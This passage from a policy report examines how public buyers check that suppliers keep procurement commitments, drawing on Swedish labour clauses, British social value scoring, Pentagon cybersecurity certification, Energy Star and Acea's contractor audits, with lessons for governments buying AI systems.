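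A programme could also improve its winners and still do little for the environment. The economist Donald Marron argued in 1997 that when governments switch to green products, they push up the price, and private customers may move to the conventional version. A manufacturer could then sell the same amount of recycled paper as before, but to government instead of private customers. Chiappinelli and colleagues found that winners' sales to customers outside government grew, which is evidence against this effect. They treat that evidence as suggestive because those sales were already following a different path before the first contract.

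GSA's AI clause is as broad as the recycling programme, since it applies the same terms across many federal purchases, but most of its demands resemble the Swedish ones. If strictness and measurability explain the American results, the closest equivalent for AI would be to publish the range of test scores for systems on the market and require agencies to buy near the top of it.

### What tender records cannot show

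An award notice records the buyer's choice of bid, not what the winner later delivers. A firm that promises paper with 80% recycled content and delivers 30% therefore looks the same in the data as one that keeps its promise. Even the American programme relies on the contractor to certify or estimate the recovered content of what it delivers. Chiappinelli and colleagues measured the emissions of whole companies, not the content of their products.

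This gap also affects the estimates, because a study that averages all buyers will report a weak effect if only some enforce their criteria, even if the enforced criteria worked very well. The Swedish data offer some support for this, since the only factor that clearly improved a bid's chance of passing was the buyer's intention to monitor. But monitoring was planned in only about 34 procurements, too few for much further analysis, and tender records do not show which buyers carried out their plans.

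To find out whether a supplier meets its commitments, someone has to examine the contract after signature, as auditors have done with social clauses, or check claimed performance directly, as Dutch carbon schemes do. The complete tender file for the housing-benefit assistant would show how many points the winner earned for accuracy, but not whether caseworkers were still using the same model a year later.

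## Audits of social clauses after the contract is signed

Tender databases leave out what buyers do after signing a contract, but auditors can find out by opening the contract file and asking the buyer. *Arbetsrättsliga villkor i offentlig upphandling* (2025), a report on labour conditions in public contracts by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, covers 70 purchases by ten public bodies. The buyers had followed up on labour conditions in only 16.

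Sweden has no statutory minimum wage. Unions and employers set pay in collective agreements, which cover nearly nine in ten employees. Since 2017, public buyers have had to write minimum pay, holiday and working hours into their larger contracts if there is a risk of unfair conditions. They must take the levels from a national collective agreement, although they cannot require the supplier to sign one. For a cleaner whose employer has no agreement, the public contract may be the only document that sets a minimum wage. But the law does not require buyers to check that suppliers pay it.

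The auditors chose purchases advertised between 2019 and 2022 so that buyers would have had time to check on their suppliers. All were in sectors that Sweden's Economic Crime Authority considers prone to labour abuses, such as construction, cleaning and transport. The auditors sent each buyer written questions, then visited it and read its files. They picked the purchases for variety, not at random, so the results are not an estimate for the whole Swedish government. However, social clauses should have been more common in these sectors than elsewhere.

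In 38 of the 70 purchases, buyers had considered whether they needed labour conditions, and in 24 they had documented their reasoning. In two cases they decided the risk was low. Of the other 68 contracts, 25 set specific levels for pay, holiday and hours, 25 had only general wording, and 18 had nothing.

### General wording in place of a wage

Some buyers asked for conditions similar to those in a collective agreement, without specifying the agreement or the wage. Riksrevisionen's *Underlag avseende granskade upphandlingar* (2025), the annex that lists every purchase, shows that Akademiska Hus, a state-owned property company, relied only on its code of conduct in eight of its nine contracts. The prison service's catering contracts required suppliers to follow Swedish labour law. Since that law sets no minimum wage, a caterer could comply with the clause and still pay far less than the wage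 in the collective agreement.

Buyers had understandable reasons for being vague. They had to find the right collective agreement, interpret it and consult the unions and employers behind it, who sometimes refused to hand over a copy. The electricity grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, used general wording in all nine of its contracts because it could not tell in advance which trades its contractors would employ. It said the alternative would probably have been no conditions at all. The Swedish Transport Administration handled this better by compiling the terms for every trade that usually works on its projects into one document, which its contracts refer to.

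A city that buys a general-purpose AI assistant has much the same problem, because it does not know every task its staff will give the system. It could follow the Transport Administration's example by keeping a list of tests for common tasks, such as assessing claims or translating letters, and referring to the list in each contract. Otherwise it could easily settle for "appropriate accuracy", the wording in the European model clauses.

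Ready-made terms helped a good deal in getting requirements into contracts, but they did not lead most buyers to check them. Sweden's procurement agency published terms for cleaning contracts in 2017 but had none for construction until 2022. Of the seven cleaning contracts in the annex, six set specific levels, but buyers followed up only two of those six. For one, the buyer met one of its two suppliers and toured the premises. For the other, a different buyer used an online self-declaration and checked staff costs and tax records.

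### Why so few buyers checked

The Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) used a broad definition of follow-up that included self-declarations and checks that a supplier had a collective agreement. The Transport Administration followed up all ten of its contracts, while the other nine bodies followed up only six of their 60. In one taxi contract with a very large number of subcontractors, the buyer monitored the suppliers' payroll taxes through a credit-checking service and emailed them to ask how they complied. The Transport Administration was the only body to examine payslips on any scale, and the only one to penalise a supplier over labour conditions. In *Government agencies rarely demand decent working conditions among suppliers*, the audit's project leader, Yvonne Thorsén, warned that without follow-up and sanctions the requirements could become "an on-paper product".

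Most buyers blamed a lack of time and knowledge. In several bodies, the department that used a service did most of the monitoring, and its staff could judge the quality of the work more easily than the workers' conditions. An underpaid cleaner may not know which public body hired the employer, or may fear losing the job by complaining. Payslips can reveal sick leave, and some buyers refused to look at them because they were unsure whether data protection law allowed it. The procurement agency added to the uncertainty by giving buyers standard terms that let them demand payslips while advising them to avoid sensitive data as far as possible. A city checking its housing-benefit assistant would have easier access to the records it needs, because it already holds the claimants' records, though an outside tester would still need permission to read them.

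In some building projects, the police ran the tender and then passed the contract to the building's landlord. They told the auditors that they therefore could not check labour conditions. In one case the police had written specific levels for these conditions into the contract, but they could not say whether anyone had followed them up.

The only remedy in the procurement agency's standard terms is immediate termination, which buyers avoid because it delays the work and makes it more expensive. A supplier that underpaid its staff was unlikely to be caught, and even if it was, the buyer would probably not terminate the contract.

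Hardly anyone checked the buyers, either. The Competition Authority, which supervises Swedish procurement, had handled three cases about labour conditions and closed two without action. In the third, it criticised Gothenburg for going too far by requiring its supplier to have a collective agreement. Rival bidders can challenge an unfair award criterion in court, but they can't see what the winner pays its staff a year later. In 2016, Sweden's Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, had questioned whether a duty that nobody can enforce counts as a duty.

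The audit does not show how many workers suppliers underpaid. The auditors considered using official registers to measure this, but concluded that they would need workplace visits and payslips, which they thought were outside their remit. They also found that several bodies had improved their routines since 2022, so newer contracts may look better.

*Att motverka arbetslivskriminalitet* (2025), a report by Stockholm's city audit office, Revisionskontoret, found the same neglect at a city committee and the municipal water and waste company. Both had a contractual right to see documents from their suppliers' own checks, for example on labour conditions, and neither used it. GSA's final AI clause also gives agencies a right to test but does not require them to. The Stockholm result suggests that many agencies will not use this right unless testing is someone's job.

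### Workplace inspections in Denmark

Copenhagen has worked against underpayment by its contractors since 2011. According to Riksrevisionen, a special city team arrives at a workplace unannounced, looks around and talks to workers and managers individually. If the team suspects a problem, it asks for records of pay and hours and compares them with the relevant collective agreement. In 2023 it carried out 261 of these document checks and found underpayment or other breaches in 58% of them. The city told suppliers to pay 112 workers about half a million Danish kroner, and demanded another 2.5 million in a case from 2021.

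The 58% figure probably overstates how common breaches are among the city's contractors, because the team picks the riskiest ones to inspect. It is also unclear how well the inspections deter suppliers. The team still finds many breaches after more than a decade, but it may have become better at choosing where to look. The checks do help some workers get their money back, which a self-declaration would be unlikely to achieve.

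The Danish state set up its own inspection unit after a national audit in 2020 found weak follow-up. The unit belongs to the road directorate and inspects contracts for five agencies. It has eight staff and a budget of 5 million kroner a year. It found more errors than expected, and many cases were complicated and slow. Denmark has since made the unit permanent.

Riksrevisionen wants Sweden to centralise part of its monitoring in a similar way. Inspectors need to understand procurement law, labour law, collective agreements and payroll records, and a small municipality cannot afford that expertise for a few contracts a year. A supplier with many public clients would deal with one inspector instead of sending similar papers to each client. The inspectors would also learn which breaches are most common in each sector. Riksrevisionen suggested a pilot linked to the state's central purchasing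 body.

One weakness of the Danish model is that the client agency still decides whether to penalise the supplier. An agency that depends on its contractor may do little with a damaging inspection report. Riksrevisionen nevertheless recommended the same division of work for Sweden.

The Swedish government agreed that centralising some monitoring would be useful, and so did the parliament's finance committee (Finansutskottet) in *Riksrevisionens rapport om arbetsrättsliga villkor i offentlig upphandling* (March 2026). But the committee rejected opposition motions that asked for more. The government's measures mostly strengthen the procurement agency and encourage small buyers to purchase together, and do not include a national inspection unit.

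The argument for centralised monitoring is probably stronger for AI than for cleaning. Inspectors have to visit each cleaning firm where it works, but hundreds of councils may use the same AI model, so one team could test it for all of them. Each council would still have to check how its own caseworkers use it.

### British social value rules, from considering to scoring

Social value is the British term for the wider benefits that a public contract can bring, such as jobs for local people. The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 required public authorities in England and Wales to consider how the services they commission could improve an area's economic, social and environmental wellbeing. An authority could comply by considering these benefits and then awarding the contract as before.

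The government made the duty more demanding in 2020 with a procurement policy note, PPN 06/20. Central government departments now had to evaluate social value in bids and, according to Bird & Bird's *Embedding Social Value in Procurements*, give it at least 10% of the weight. A new Social Value Model set out the criteria under five themes, and buyers could choose the outcomes that suited the contract. Policy@Manchester (2020) called this a "big tent" approach.

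PPN 002 replaced that note in 2025 and rearranged the model around the government's "missions", one of which was clean energy. In August 2026 the government published PPN 026, which applies to tenders from 1 January 2027. UK Government's *The Social Value Model* (2026) gives its text. It has two outcomes, good jobs and skills, with three criteria under each:

- creating or keeping high-quality jobs, fair working conditions, and fair pay
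- training or retraining, progression at work, and a pipeline of future workers

| Rule | What buyers must do | Minimum weight | Place of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 Act | Consider social value when commissioning services | None | One of three kinds of wellbeing |
| PPN 06/20 | Score it, choosing from five themes | 10% | Climate change was a theme |
| PPN 002 (2025) | Score the quality of proposals, not the amount promised | 10% | Clean energy was a mission |
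| PPN 026 (2026) | Score it on jobs and skills | 10% from £1 million, 20% from £5 million | No criterion |

Social criteria now carry more weight but cover fewer aims. Under PPN 026, a bidder earns nothing towards the required 10% or 20% for cutting emissions or waste. The note mentions clean energy only as an example of a field that needs skilled workers. Economic inequality and equal opportunity are no longer separate themes, as they were in 2020, although bidders can earn points for helping people who face barriers to work. Wellbeing now refers to the contractor's workforce. Buyers may still score environmental quality separately if it relates to the contract, but it is no longer part of the model.

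Haigh (2026), the minister responsible, explained the change to two parliamentary committees, saying that the new model focused on young people who are not in work, education or training. She gave 45 days of work experience as an example of what the Prime Minister wanted to see. A narrower model should be easier for buyers to understand and check. But an aim that depends on a ministerial list can be dropped when the list changes, and firms that invested in cleaner operations to earn points will no longer earn them that way.

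Marks given under the model also leave fewer for other criteria. A central government department that tenders for a £6 million AI system in 2027 must give at least 20% of the score to jobs and skills if one of the criteria is relevant and proportionate. The model sets no minimum for safety or human oversight.

### Did scoring favour large firms?

The think tank Re:State criticised social value scoring in *Procure and simple* (Hill and Eke, 2025), which argued that the procurement system had become too focused on complying with complex rules. According to Jenkins, one of its objections was that buyers scored social value by quantity, so large suppliers could earn more marks by promising more. A firm with 5,000 employees can offer 50 apprenticeships much more easily than a firm with 20 employees can offer two. Re:State's *Why procurement shouldn’t be based on social value* added that the paperwork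 prices small companies out of bidding. The think tank welcomed the decision to exempt contracts below £1 million.

Spending data loosely fit this criticism. *Improving accountability in government procurement* (Paxton and Davies, 2024) reports that small and medium-sized firms' direct share of central government procurement spending fell from 12% in 2018 to 7% in 2023. In local government, where the 10% rule did not apply, their share rose from 24% to 30%. But central contracts are larger, which makes them harder for small firms to win, and about half of government spending with small firms reaches them through other companies. The figures also start before the 10% rule, so they can't isolate its effect.

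Jenkins, a partner at the consultancy Akerlof, replied that PPN 002 had already dealt with the problem by telling buyers to judge proposals on quality, not scale. This is only a partial answer, because scoring by quality removes the reward for big numbers but increases the reward for good writing, and Jenkins points out that large firms have dedicated bid teams.

Jenkins agreed with much of Re:State's diagnosis. She would make legal compliance, payment terms and modern slavery pass/fail tests instead of scoring them, and use lighter assessments for contracts below £5 million. *Signed sealed delivered*, from small-business campaigners, went further and proposed that, in most contracts below £5 million, local companies with fewer than about 50 staff should automatically receive full marks for social value. *Our Response to the Re:State ‘Procure and Simple’ Report*, written by Jones for the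 Institute for Social Value, a practitioners' body, opposed automatic scoring for certain types of supplier because it could undermine fairness and delivery. Jones has a point about delivery, because a firm that earns marks for its size has promised nothing that the buyer could check later.

Jenkins and Jones both work in the field they defend, and the small-business campaigners would benefit from their own proposal. Their arguments can still be right, but none of them gives figures on how the marks changed who won contracts.

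### Whether suppliers kept their promises

There is little evidence of what suppliers delivered. The Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford University, concluded that most public bodies cannot show measurable results from their contracts, even though social value policies are over ten years old. The data were fragmented, and authorities rarely linked them to bidders' promises. Nobody has collected the information needed to tell whether suppliers kept those promises.

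Firms that sell social value measurement often publish large totals in pounds. They usually calculate these by multiplying activities that suppliers report, such as weeks of apprenticeship, by a standard value for each. The totals are weak evidence of delivery, because they rely on suppliers' own reports and the measurement firms benefit from large figures. They may also count an apprentice whom the supplier would have hired anyway.

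Academic research is more independent but covers a narrower field. *Buying Social Justice Through Procurement* (Wright, Conley and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 109 procurement officers and others in Britain, interviews with 33 experts and nine examples of good practice, all with a focus on construction. It cites the team's earlier finding that social procurement can make the workforce on major projects more diverse. Such projects have unusually large budgets and attract much political attention, so the result may not apply to ordinary contracts. The study lists contract management among the barriers to effective practice.

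Paxton and Davies found a similar weakness in British procurement generally. Junior staff without commercial expertise often monitored the contracts, and buyers hardly ever used their powers to exclude suppliers that had performed badly. Paxton and Davies wrote for the Institute for Government, a think tank, in a joint report with the data firm Tussell and the software firm AutogenAI. The finding matches Jenkins's complaint that "massive effort goes into award, little into contract management".

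Under PPN 026, buyers should set at least one performance indicator for social value in contracts worth £5 million or more, publish it and report on it at least once a year. They can also consider poor results when deciding whether to exclude a supplier from later tenders.

Under the model, social value makes up 20% of the quality score when a buyer picks the bid with the lowest price per quality mark. Suppose that two firms bid for a contract worth about £10 million and tie at 60 of the 80 other quality marks. Firm A earns 12 of the 20 marks for social value and firm B earns 18, giving them totals of 72 and 78. B can then charge up to 8.3% more than A, or about £830,000, and still win. If the promised jobs cost B £300,000 to provide, B can profit from the promise even if it keeps it, and it saves the £300,000 if it breaks the promise unnoticed.

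Publishing an indicator makes a breach easier to detect, and the threat of exclusion gives suppliers a reason to avoid one. However, the rule requires only one indicator, so a buyer with several promises to choose from could pick whichever is easiest to track. A count of work-experience days also would not show whether the young people later found jobs. The threat of exclusion is weakest where the government depends on a few suppliers. Most of the first annual results under the new model will probably not appear before 2028.

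## Self-declared compliance in technology purchasing

Nobody knows how many British suppliers kept their social value promises, but in a few technology purchases someone checked suppliers' declarations against the facts. These cases are the closest precedents for the test reports, system cards and attestations that AI suppliers now give governments. The best documented case involves American defence contractors.

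### Missing security at defence contractors

Defence contractors often keep controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own computers. CUI is government material that is not secret but may not be published, such as technical data about a weapon. Since 2017, a standard contract clause has required firms that hold CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For eight years, the Defense Department largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

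In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to examine how contractors protected controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own networks. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, dropped 17 because the contract had expired or the firm held no CUI on its own network, and added one firm from an earlier audit. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reported weaknesses at all ten. At least seven did not consistently require multifactor authentication, which combines a password with something the user holds, such as a token. Seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. The sample was small and not random, so these figures can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

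At one contractor, the system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, and believed it was not standard for them. Another thought its building was secure enough to make it unnecessary. A third switched it on during the audit. None of this sounds like a plan to deceive the government. The second firm substituted its own judgment for the requirement, and an AI supplier could easily do the same with a safety test it considers pointless.

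Contracting offices had no process for checking a firm's security before the award or during the contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved CUI. Reporting an incident also does little good if nobody at the agency is responsible for acting on the report. In one case, a contractor itself identified that classified information had spilled onto a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency acted promptly, and the material stayed there for almost two years.

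Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents, but that count leaves out any they missed or chose not to report.

The inspector general recommended that buyers validate compliance at least once a year. It also wanted passwords of at least 15 characters, but the department's chief information officer rejected this, arguing that federal rules on CUI did not allow the stricter requirement. The DoD Office of Inspector General still lists two recommendations as open. According to CSIS, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all of them violated the NIST standards.

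### Outside assessors

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it set up in 2020 and simplified after contractors complained about complexity and cost. The programme was meant to check whether firms had met existing security requirements, and for most of them it added no new ones. The table follows the description in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

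| Level | Information the firm handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The firm, or an accredited outside assessor if the CUI is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The Defense Department expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). The defence supply chain has about 200,000 companies, so 35% is roughly 70,000.

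The department planned four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and added self-assessments to new contracts. Phase II would have added outside assessments in November 2026, Phase III would have added government assessments in November 2027, and Phase IV would have extended the programme to all covered contracts in November 2028. An outside assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews employees, and tests a selection of the security measures.

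### What outside assessment cost

The Pentagon estimated that a first Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and much of the rest would cover the firm's own time preparing evidence. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. PreVeil, which sells compliance software to defence contractors, put the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000 for each of about 80,000 companies, or $2.4 billion to $4 billion for one round.

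Most of the gap between $102,000 and $594,000 is the cost of the security itself, which the Pentagon left out because firms holding CUI had been required to have it since 2017. A firm new to defence work has to pay the whole bill before it can win its first contract, which gives an advantage to incumbents whose networks already comply. But an established contractor that needs to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass had probably been promising security that it didn't have. Much of the cost that contractors blamed on CMMC came from requirements they had already agreed to meet.

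Industry comments support this reading. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of Federal News Network reporting by the security company Hive Systems, describes 997 responses to a government request for views. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation, and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some also cited assessors' fees.

The government would have paid for much of contractors' compliance costs. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), Pentagon official Bostjanick said of these costs that "they're going to pass it on to the government". The costs also spread further than the rules required, because main contractors began to demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not involve CUI, in case it later did. CSIS compares this to buying insurance, which seems right. A flow-down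 term can therefore expand as well as shrink as it passes down the supply chain.

There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if they could not meet demand, and that frequent waivers could undermine the whole programme. By August 2026 there were over 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits them, and about 2,000 contractors, or 3% of the 70,000, had certificates.

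As of September 2025, 267 people in the defence purchasing workforce had finished the introductory course on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The programme's managers wanted 70% of the workforce, or about 113,000 people, to take it within a year.

### What outside assessors still miss

The Cyber AB had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and it acknowledges that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it then paid for and the government's official one. It blames a conflict of interest that any firm would have, because security staff fill in the self-assessment and report the results to their own managers, who may see every gap as the staff's failure. An AI developer's safety team is in much the same position when it writes up its own tests for customers.

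But The Cyber AB also says it wrote documents in the wording and format it had been strongly advised to use in order to pass, and ran some exercises solely to satisfy the assessment. It thought this paperwork did little for its security. This account is credible because it counts against the system The Cyber AB runs. The Cyber AB's claim that there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside verification deserves more caution, since its role depends on that view.

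A certificate also describes a firm only as it was when assessed, yet it lasts three years, during which the firm may add a cloud service, change its software or hire careless staff. The Cyber AB lists uncontrolled changes among its main difficulties since passing its assessment, because a new system can change what falls within the assessed boundary. The yearly affirmation required between assessments is another self-declaration. If the supplier of an AI assistant replaced the model twice a year, a three-year certificate would spend most of its term describing a model no longer in use.

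The competence of the assessors is also a concern. The law firm Wiley's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* reports that government auditors found gaps in the process for authorising them. Contractors also choose and pay their own assessor, an arrangement that has caused problems in other kinds of audit. The Pentagon wants contractors to lose less data, but there seems to be no public evidence yet on whether certified firms lose less than others.

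### The pause of July 2026

The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. The department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Self-assessments and some government-led checks stayed in force, and a task force got 60 days to review the programme. Officials had to remove outside-assessment requirements from tenders that were already open. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in the 2025 financial year, supported the decision.

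The task force has since set out short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. According to Hive Systems, the options include clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. By the end of October the department had approved none of them.

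The Pentagon again relies mainly on the compliance scores that contractors give themselves. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that those scores had reached an all-time high and that the contractors doubted them.

### The case for taking suppliers at their word

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for self-declaration. It costs far less than an outside assessment, so small firms can afford to bid, and it takes effect at once because firms don't have to wait for an assessor. In the United States, it also carries legal liability. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a firm that knowingly makes a false claim to get paid. Private individuals who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

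The Justice Department has used the Act against contractors over cybersecurity. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and stresses that a firm can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaks into its systems. MORSE had scored itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, an outside consultant later told MORSE that its real score was −142, and the firm did not correct the record until after it received a subpoena.

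Lawyers think the Defense Department's pause in cyber certification may have increased the risk of False Claims Act liability (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* explains that self-assessment is now the main means of verification, so its accuracy matters more.

How well the threat deters a firm depends on its chance of getting caught. A firm could save as much as $492,000 (the Small Business Administration's $594,000 minus the Pentagon's $102,000 for the assessment) by declaring security that it hasn't installed. Honesty is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above about 11% for a firm that expects to pay $4.6 million when caught, or 56% for one that expects to pay $875,000. With so many contractors and so few known settlements, the real chance is probably well below either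 figure, although a whistleblower inside the firm can raise it a good deal.

Liability also works better against lies than against poor checking. MORSE had its true score, but the Cyber AB seems to have assessed itself in good faith and still got a flattering result, and the False Claims Act does not punish honest mistakes. The Cyber AB's argument that self-declaration failed "even under the presupposed deterrence of the False Claims Act" fits the inspector general's findings. A British city would have even less to rely on, because British law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from a dishonest contractor.

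PreVeil proposes a compromise in which small firms would assess themselves but keep evidence that an auditor could examine, with real consequences for misleading statements, while larger companies would still need outside certification. PreVeil would profit from this, since it sells documentation software to small firms. The design is still better than a signature alone, because an official can check a sample of the evidence without paying for a full assessment of every supplier.

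### The secure-software attestation

The White House tried self-declaration on a larger scale. In September 2022, after Russian hackers had reached federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds' network software, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain an attestation from the producers of software they used. A senior company officer had to sign a form declaring that the company followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the systems on which it built its software. The government published the final form in March 2024. A company could submit an outside assessment instead, and one that couldn't attest to a practice could file a plan to adopt it.

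No one was responsible for routinely checking the forms against the companies' actual practices. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration ordered a system in which companies would submit evidence for central validation, but the Trump administration dropped the plan that June. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the 2022 requirement itself, saying it was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

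The attestation therefore ended without a published error rate. Its supporters had no evidence of safer software to weigh against critics' objections to the paperwork. The same could happen with AI documentation. If agencies collect system cards for a few years and never test one against the system it describes, they will have little evidence to offer when somebody proposes to abolish the requirement.

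### Accessibility reports

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers usually respond with an accessibility conformance report on a standard template. For each criterion, such as whether a user can operate every function from a keyboard, the supplier states that the product supports it, partially supports it or does not support it, and may add remarks.

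The format is better than most because it breaks a vague aim into specific claims that anyone with the product and some training can test. In 2015 Laura DeLancey, an American librarian, tested suppliers' claims about databases that libraries buy and found that a sizeable minority were wrong. Her sample was small and covered only one part of the market. But unlike the auditors who visited the defence contractors, she didn't need the suppliers' cooperation or their internal records.

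Many errors in such reports can occur without dishonesty. A marketing department may fill in the template without testing anything, or reuse the report from an older version of the product. The rating "partially supports" can cover a trivial fault or one that shuts out every blind user. The government responded mainly by improving agencies' own testing. The Department of Homeland Security developed a common test method, called Trusted Tester, and certifies people to use it, so that two agencies testing the same product should reach the same result. Agencies can still use the suppliers' reports to decide where to look first, and public buyers could use AI vendors' fact sheets in a similar way.

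### A petrol-powered alarm clock

When US agencies buy equipment that uses energy, they must generally choose products with the Energy Star label or an equivalent federal efficiency rating. Until 2010, manufacturers of most products could earn the label by reporting their own efficiency figures. Under that system, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented four companies and submitted 20 bogus products, 15 of which received the label. The programme rejected two and did not respond on the other three.

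One of the successful products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a "room air cleaner", which the fake company's website showed as an electric heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Any official who had looked at the picture would have stopped the application. Two of the invented companies also received enquiries from real firms that wanted to buy their products, because the programme had listed the invented companies as partners.

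The investigation showed that the programme would have caught very few manufacturers that exaggerated, though not how many did, because the investigators chose absurd products to test the process. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the label with the Department of Energy, changed the rules within a year. Since 2011 manufacturers have needed test results from a laboratory that the agency recognises, and an independent certification body has to review those results before a product can carry the label. The certification bodies also retest a share of the models each year, including some from shops or warehouses.

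This reform has outlasted both the software attestation and Phase II of CMMC, most likely because a refrigerator is easy to test. A laboratory needs the product, a power meter and an agreed method, and can ignore the manufacturer's internal procedures. One test covers every unit of the model, so the cost per sale is small. A CMMC assessor has to examine each company separately, including its people and habits as well as its machines.

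An AI model falls somewhere between the two. One good test of how it handles benefit claims could serve every council that uses it, and unannounced tests of the version in use would be the equivalent of the retesting in shops. But no laboratory can measure whether the developer trains its staff, protects its systems or reports incidents. The city would have to send someone to check those promises, as the Pentagon was about to do, or take the supplier's word.

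## Trials of audited performance and verified promises

A buyer gains very little from audits if the results have no consequences. Acea, which supplies electricity and water in the Rome area, had audited its contractors' work before 2007. Its contracts allowed penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were too inefficient. After some deadly accidents, its managers decided to count contractors' inspection results when awarding new work.

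Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) tracked the next ten years in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*. The share of inspected safety and quality standards that contractors met rose from about 25% to about 90%, and Acea paid almost nothing extra. The researchers helped design the reform, so they were not neutral observers, but they had 302,634 individual scores from 8,974 audits. No other study of public contracts provides such detailed evidence that a requirement can remain effective after the contract is signed.

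### What Acea measured

The reform covered maintenance and upgrades of the electricity grid and public lighting. Acea's engineers considered these jobs similar enough to judge against one list of 136 items, each with a weight from 2 to 10. Wearing protective equipment and having a first-aid kit on site each had a weight of 10, and paintwork on electrical cabinets had a weight of 2. Inspectors gave each item a 1 if the contractor complied and a 0 if not, and skipped items they could not check on that visit. A typical audit covered 34 items. The contractor's index was the weighted share of items it had passed over the previous 12 months.

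Acea randomly chose which worksites to inspect each week. It also randomly divided its 12 auditors into teams of three and randomly assigned the teams to contracts. A contractor therefore had little chance to prepare for a visit or befriend its inspector. The auditors' pay and promotion did not depend on the scores they gave.

Under the new award rule, price counted for 75% and the index for 25%:

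score = 0.75 × (1 − price ÷ reserve price) + 0.25 × index

Bidders offered a discount from the reserve price. If that price was €500,000 and two firms had indices of 0.9 and 0.6, the first firm's better record gave it an advantage of 0.075, and the second had to bid €50,000 less to match it. A firm that stayed at 25% compliance while a rival reached 90% would have had to offer an extra discount of about 22 percentage points, roughly equal to the average winning discount before the reform.

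Because new firms had no record to score, Acea gave any firm with fewer than seven audits in the past year the average index of the bidders in that auction. Lundberg, Arve and colleagues recommend much the same rule for mature markets in *SNS Economic Policy Council Report 2022*. They favour ratings based partly on subjective judgement, like online hotel reviews, because these can reward quality that a buyer could not prove in court. Acea's yes-or-no items were narrower, but a contractor could check and dispute them.

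### How contractors responded

The new audits began on 16 October 2007. Acea told contractors only that it was replacing paper inspection notes with digital ones. On 20 December it said it planned to use the scores in future awards. It held four more meetings over the next 13 months, at which it showed contractors how a better index would help them win contracts. It also privately told each firm its own index and published the distribution across all firms.

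Acea continued to award contracts on price alone until May 2010. Until then, firms could build a good record only by winning work that inspectors could audit. Overall compliance passed 80% before the first auction under the new rule and later settled at around 90%. The table gives the average share of items that contractors passed in four of the 12 categories.

| Category | Before the announcement | Announced, but awards still on price | Awards on price and record | Price-only awards again |
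|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety, such as first-aid kits | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Site order, such as fences and signs | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Documents | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |

The timing suggests that the announcement affected contractors more than inspection did, although inspection alone could have made them more careful. A statistical test that searched the monthly figures for sudden changes, without being given any dates, picked out the first announcement. Contractors also responded to the weights. Before the announcement, each extra point of weight made an item about 2.6 percentage points less likely to pass. Afterwards, it made the item about 1.1 percentage points more likely to pass. Items that a firm could fix cheaply within a month, such as missing helmets, were also more likely to pass than slower ones, as one would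 expect if contractors were making real changes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted this shift of effort towards measured tasks. It did little visible damage at Acea, probably because the list covered most of what a good job required. The index did not include delays or cost overruns, and neither got worse.

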